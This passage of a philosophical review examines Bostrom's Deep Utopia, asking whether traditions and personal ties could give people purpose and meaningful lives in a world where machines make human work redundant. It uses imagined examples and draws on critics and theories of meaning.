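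The criticism doesn't apply to this part of the book, since leftist academics are not known for their devotion to ancestors. Ford and colleagues argue that almost every society has kept up relations with its dead, and that the modern West is the exception. Honour also fits Bostrom's argument quite well, because nobody can be brave on someone else's behalf. But a solved world might offer few occasions for bravery, and it could not offer real conquest without letting somebody be conquered.

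Hanson also argues that future cultures will change a great deal. He recalls that people in the Soviet Union once assumed that intelligent aliens would be communists. In *Book review: Deep Utopia*, Peter McCluskey (2024) agrees, and regards the values Bostrom tries to satisfy as mostly adaptations to recent conditions. If he lived for millions of years, he would expect his feelings about having a purpose at all to change greatly.

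They are probably right about the change, but the argument only requires that people in a solved world inherit some practices that call for their own participation. These need not include Yom Kippur or Easter. The argument could still fail if customs changed completely every ten years, because people would then have fashions rather than traditions. People might also stop wanting purpose. McCluskey notes that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to it, and he finds this a stronger answer than those Bostrom spends most of the book on. If people did stop wanting purpose, Bostrom's argument would help nobody, but the problem it was meant to solve would also be gone.

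It matters to people alive today which traditions survive. A man who says Kaddish, the Jewish mourning prayer, for his father wants somebody to go on saying that prayer, and it is little comfort to him that people in a million years will have rituals of some kind. He can act on that wish by passing the prayer on to his children. An AI tutor could teach them the words more efficiently, but it couldn't show them that the prayer matters to him.

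Ginevra Davis's objection in Arena Magazine goes deeper, because she doubts that the participants would be people at all. She calls it a fantasy that *Homo sapiens* would rule a solved universe with its biology and savanna desires intact. She thinks such a world would mostly be home to "post-evolutionary life forms" and non-biological minds. Bostrom can hardly object to the premise, since he describes human nature at that stage as "fully malleable" on his page for the book. Hammerton also thinks the book's technologies would make people post-human.

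The argument from traditions doesn't require a human body, however. A mind running on a computer could miss its grandmother, and could have promised her something. But if such minds can keep a tradition, Bostrom needs to explain why his robots can't. A plausible explanation is that the robots in his example are tools that people send in their place, with no attachment of their own to what they do. The reason can't be the material they are made of, so a conscious machine that grew up in a tradition and cared about it would be a member like any other.

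Bostrom claimed that the *tradition* would not continue without its participants, but a congregation of devout machines could keep Easter going indefinitely. A human member could then stay at home without putting Easter at risk, as most churchgoers can now. Her remaining reasons to go would be ones that other worshippers can't act on for her, such as a promise to her grandmother or her own wish to worship.

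## Would a life built on these purposes be meaningful?

A woman who knits a scarf for a friend has a purpose for three weeks, but few people would call the scarf the meaning of her life. She could fulfil dozens of such purposes and still wonder whether her life as a whole meant anything. So even if sociocultural entanglement gave people in a solved world plenty to do, it might not give their lives meaning, which Bostrom discusses separately from purpose.

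The philosopher Thaddeus Metz writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007, last revised June 2026) that most analytic philosophers regard meaning as good for its own sake, a matter of degree, and distinct from both happiness and moral uprightness. They usually find it in love, discovery and art, but not in a lifetime plugged into a machine that produces pleasant experiences.

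Utopians could easily feel that their lives were meaningful. Scott Alexander observes in Astral Codex Ten that people often call a drug trip or a mystical vision the most meaningful experience of their lives, and that utopians could have such experiences whenever they liked. The worry is that they would mistakenly feel their lives were full of meaning.

### Loving the good without producing it

Bostrom approaches the question through Metz's theory. Hammerton explains that, for Metz, one crucial ingredient of a meaningful life is an orientation towards the good that actually produces value. Someone who develops a vaccine has this, as does someone who teaches children to read, on a smaller scale. Hammerton adds that if machines make all human effort redundant, people can no longer produce value, so their lives lack this ingredient. Philosophers already discuss a milder version of this problem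 in the workplace. According to Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue that automation can leave "gaps" in achievement when people no longer play a crucial role in producing something valuable.

Someone whose help is redundant may still produce value. A woman who pulls a child out of a pond has saved the child, even if a rescue robot was ready to do it. Redundancy threatens Metz's condition only if producing value means making things better than they would otherwise have been. Many people would accept that stricter standard, since a woman who pushed the robot aside to make her own life more meaningful would have contributed very little and might have put the child at risk.

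Sociocultural entanglement can meet even the stricter standard, since no machine could have given B a scarf that A knitted, but the value is small. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Metz lists his own view among those that find meaning in exercising one's rational nature in exceptional ways, and knitting a scarf hardly seems exceptional.

Bostrom himself responds by asking why people should have to produce value at all. They could orient themselves towards the good by being virtuous and by loving and appreciating the good things around them, and a solved world would give them better opportunities to do so than the present one. He asks why this isn't enough to make their lives meaningful.

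Whether such a life would be meaningful depends on how much meaning people want. An amateur astronomer who has loved the night sky for sixty years without discovering anything surely has some meaning in her life because of that love. If her equally devoted neighbour also discovered a comet, the neighbour's life seems to have a little more. Appreciation therefore seems enough for some meaning, but not for as much as people can have when there are still things to find and fix.

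Bostrom's suggestion is also less unusual than it may sound. Metz reports that objective theories, on which meaning depends partly on what is really worthwhile, typically require a person to do something, but that deliberating or seeing things in a certain way can be enough. Loving the good could plausibly count too. A few philosophers have recently gone further and argued that being loved, or even resting, can give a life some meaning.

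### Encompassing transcendental purpose

Bostrom then offers his own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". A reviewer on Goodreads sets out the definition, on which a purpose is the meaning of somebody's life if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. The purpose is encompassing for that person.
2. The person has a strong reason to embrace it.
3. The reason comes from a context of justification outside the person's mundane existence.

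Chace attributes this account to Metz, while Hammerton attributes it to Bostrom. Hammerton appears to be right, because Metz describes his own theory quite differently. The most similar view in Metz's survey is the philosopher Mintoff's 2008 proposal that meaning comes from achieving long-lasting goals that are broad in scope. Hammerton says that Bostrom has combined familiar elements in a somewhat original way.

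As Chace explains it, a purpose is encompassing if it absorbs a lot of a person's time and energy. An hour of stamp collecting on Sundays can't be the meaning of a life, but a lifetime of composing operas might be. The same purpose can be encompassing for one person and not for another. This fits Bostrom's remark, which Chace quotes, that asking someone the meaning of life is "like asking their recommendation for shoe size".

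The demand for a strong reason excludes projects that fill a life to no good end. A stock example in the philosophical literature is a person who devotes himself to keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on his head. Peer, the character who rewired himself to love carving chair legs, may also be excluded, depending on where reasons come from. If strong desires are enough to create strong reasons, Peer gave himself a reason when he gave himself the desire, and anyone with autopotency could do the same. But Chace takes the theory to be objectivist, in which case people could not make something meaningful just by deciding that it was.

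The last condition requires the reason to come from beyond a person's everyday concerns, such as staying comfortable or keeping the house in order. God's plan would qualify, but so could a political cause or the history of a people.

None of the conditions requires producing value. Hammerton considers this crucial because it means loving and appreciating the good could be enough for a meaningful life. But a purpose, as Bostrom defines it, takes effort over time, and with autopotency a person could turn herself overnight into someone who loved the good perfectly and effortlessly. Either "purpose" has a looser sense in the theory of meaning, or she would have to refuse that change and learn to love the good slowly.

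The definition also gives criteria for the meaning of a life without identifying anything that meets them. In the book, the dean ends the final lecture before Bostrom can go further, and his students complain that the answer "got lost in the literary upholstery".

### Clara and Tomas

Two imagined lives show how much the theory asks of sociocultural entanglement. Neither the examples nor the verdicts on them are Bostrom's.

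Clara lives in a solved world and has many friends. Each year she knits a few presents, speaks at a wedding or two, and cooks a birthday dinner for her brother, who insists that she make it herself. These take perhaps forty days. She spends the rest of the year playing golf, watching birds and talking, and she is very happy.

Clara has good reasons for her gifts and favours, because people she loves want them from her, though it is debatable whether reasons to cook a dinner count as strong. The gifts and favours aren't encompassing, and doing more of them wouldn't make them so, because her friends need only a limited number. She might instead regard them all as parts of a single purpose, being a good friend, which could encompass her whole life. But this purpose may not meet the last condition, because the people who give her reason to pursue it make up her everyday life, and what she does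 for them, such as cooking a birthday dinner, is mundane.

Tomas belongs to a people whose history survives in three hundred songs. At twenty he starts learning them by ear from his aunt. The singers have never allowed written texts and now don't allow brain edits either, so learning the songs takes him fifteen years. After that he sings at every wedding and through the midwinter festival, and he trains two pupils.

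Tomas's purpose is encompassing, at least while the singers keep their rules. His reason also comes from outside his everyday life, because he owes the songs to the dead who made them and to the people who will sing them next. The future may matter here as much as the past. Metz reports Samuel Scheffler's view that very little meaning would remain in people's lives if humanity were going to die out soon. If Scheffler is right, a safe and lasting civilisation would benefit Tomas.

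It is harder to say whether his reason is strong. Honouring ancestors is one of Bostrom's quiet values, so it may be the strongest reason Tomas has left without being a strong one. He can point out that a whole community wants the songs and that generations of singers devoted their lives to them. If the songs are hymns and his people discover that there is no God, he loses part of his reason but keeps the part that concerns his aunt.

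Tomas might also live for a thousand years, and after ten thousand weddings he could start to resemble Peer. Some philosophers in Metz's survey think extreme repetition makes a life less meaningful even if its parts are good. Bostrom's conditions don't directly cover repetition, but under Metz's theory, as Chace describes it, a meaningful life should show originality and improve overall.

Tomas therefore has a good claim to a meaningful life on Bostrom's account, and Clara has a weak one. This is a difficulty for the argument, because most people's ties to others are more like Clara's.

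### Rival theories and other goods

Clara would do better on some other theories. The philosopher Susan Wolf holds that "meaning arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". Clara loves her friends and they are worth loving, so her life seems to qualify as meaningful even though no single purpose fills it. She and Tomas would probably both score low on a theory that measures meaning by good consequences, since a solved world has so little left to improve.

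Hammerton complains that Bostrom presents one plausible theory on which utopian lives could be highly meaningful but doesn't systematically defend it against its competitors. A defence would have to deal with cases like a mother who spends thirty years looking after a severely disabled son. Her purpose is encompassing and her reason is as strong as any, but that reason comes from the person at the centre of her everyday life. If the last condition excludes her, it seems a bad condition. If it includes her because love for a child reaches beyond the everyday, Clara can fairly ask why love for a brother doesn't.

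Hammerton's other complaint is that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh one kind of value against another. Bostrom suggests that the pleasure and beauty of utopian lives might make up for a shortage of meaning, but without a way to compare these values, it is hard to say whether the trade is a good one. Hammerton allows that Bostrom might reply that he never intended to write a technical work on value.

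Bostrom has since played down the importance of meaning to the book. In *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity's 'Big Retirement'*, a 2026 Wired interview, Levy said he worried less about the meaning of life than about whether people could support themselves. Bostrom replied that the book "is not only about meaning", which is one of several values it considers, and compared having to spend half one's waking hours on unwanted work to "a partial form of slavery". In 2025, Futurism quoted him as saying that without jobs people would need "different bases for our self-worth and dignity". He does not revise or extend his theory of meaning in any of these remarks.

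His answer to Levy is a fair description of the book, but it makes Hammerton's question about trade-offs harder to avoid. If meaning is one value among several, people need some idea of how much of it to give up for the others. Some cases are easy, such as that of a hospice nurse who would lose her vocation if nobody died any more but would presumably be delighted for her patients. It is much harder to advise someone who already lives in a solved world and wonders whether to give up some of its comforts for a more meaningful life.

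### Work and ordinary lives

Bostrom's theory is unlikely to satisfy Agatonović, who ties meaning to work and points out that work has traditionally been a means of self-realisation. He also warns that a world dominated by autonomous machines could leave humanity "enslaved by its own ideas".

If work matters because people develop their abilities and achieve something with them, Tomas has what Agatonović wants from work. He spent fifteen years mastering a difficult art, and other people can hear the result. He doesn't need a wage for this. Danaher, whom Scripter quotes, argues that people can also find excellence, community, status and a way to contribute to society in unpaid activities, and would do so more often if their jobs didn't take up their time. Agatonović's objection has more force against Clara's life, in which little depends on her developing any ability very far.

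Scripter thinks this sort of reply overlooks how people's own histories shape what is meaningful to them. Even if there are plenty of other sources of meaning, people can't simply switch to them. He is writing about the period in which machines take over jobs quickly, well before anything like a solved world, and he calls the sudden, widespread losses of meaning he fears "meaning whacks" and "meaning wipes". A translator who loses her profession at fifty could learn Tomas's songs, but they wouldn't have the same hold on her, because she has no aunt who sang them. For the same reason, a tradition like his can't be handed out to the newly unemployed.

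Others want to make a grand contribution to the world, and Alexander concedes that this may be impossible in a solved world. He replies that most people today are "just sort of getting by" without making one, and that they could go on doing that in utopia while feeling blissful. James, in his notes on Goodreads, makes a similar point about discovery. On the strictest view he considers, a discovery counts only if nobody has made it before and the discoverer was aiming directly at some external goal. He points out that many people never make such a discovery, and their lives still seem obviously worthwhile.

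This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only people like Einstein have meaningful lives, but it is less reassuring about everybody else. A bus driver gets sixty people to work each morning, and they notice if he doesn't turn up. Ordinary lives are full of small contributions like this, and a solved world would do away with most of them. Sociocultural entanglement could preserve a few. Clara could still contribute by cooking her brother's birthday dinner, because he would mind if a robot cooked it, however good it tasted.
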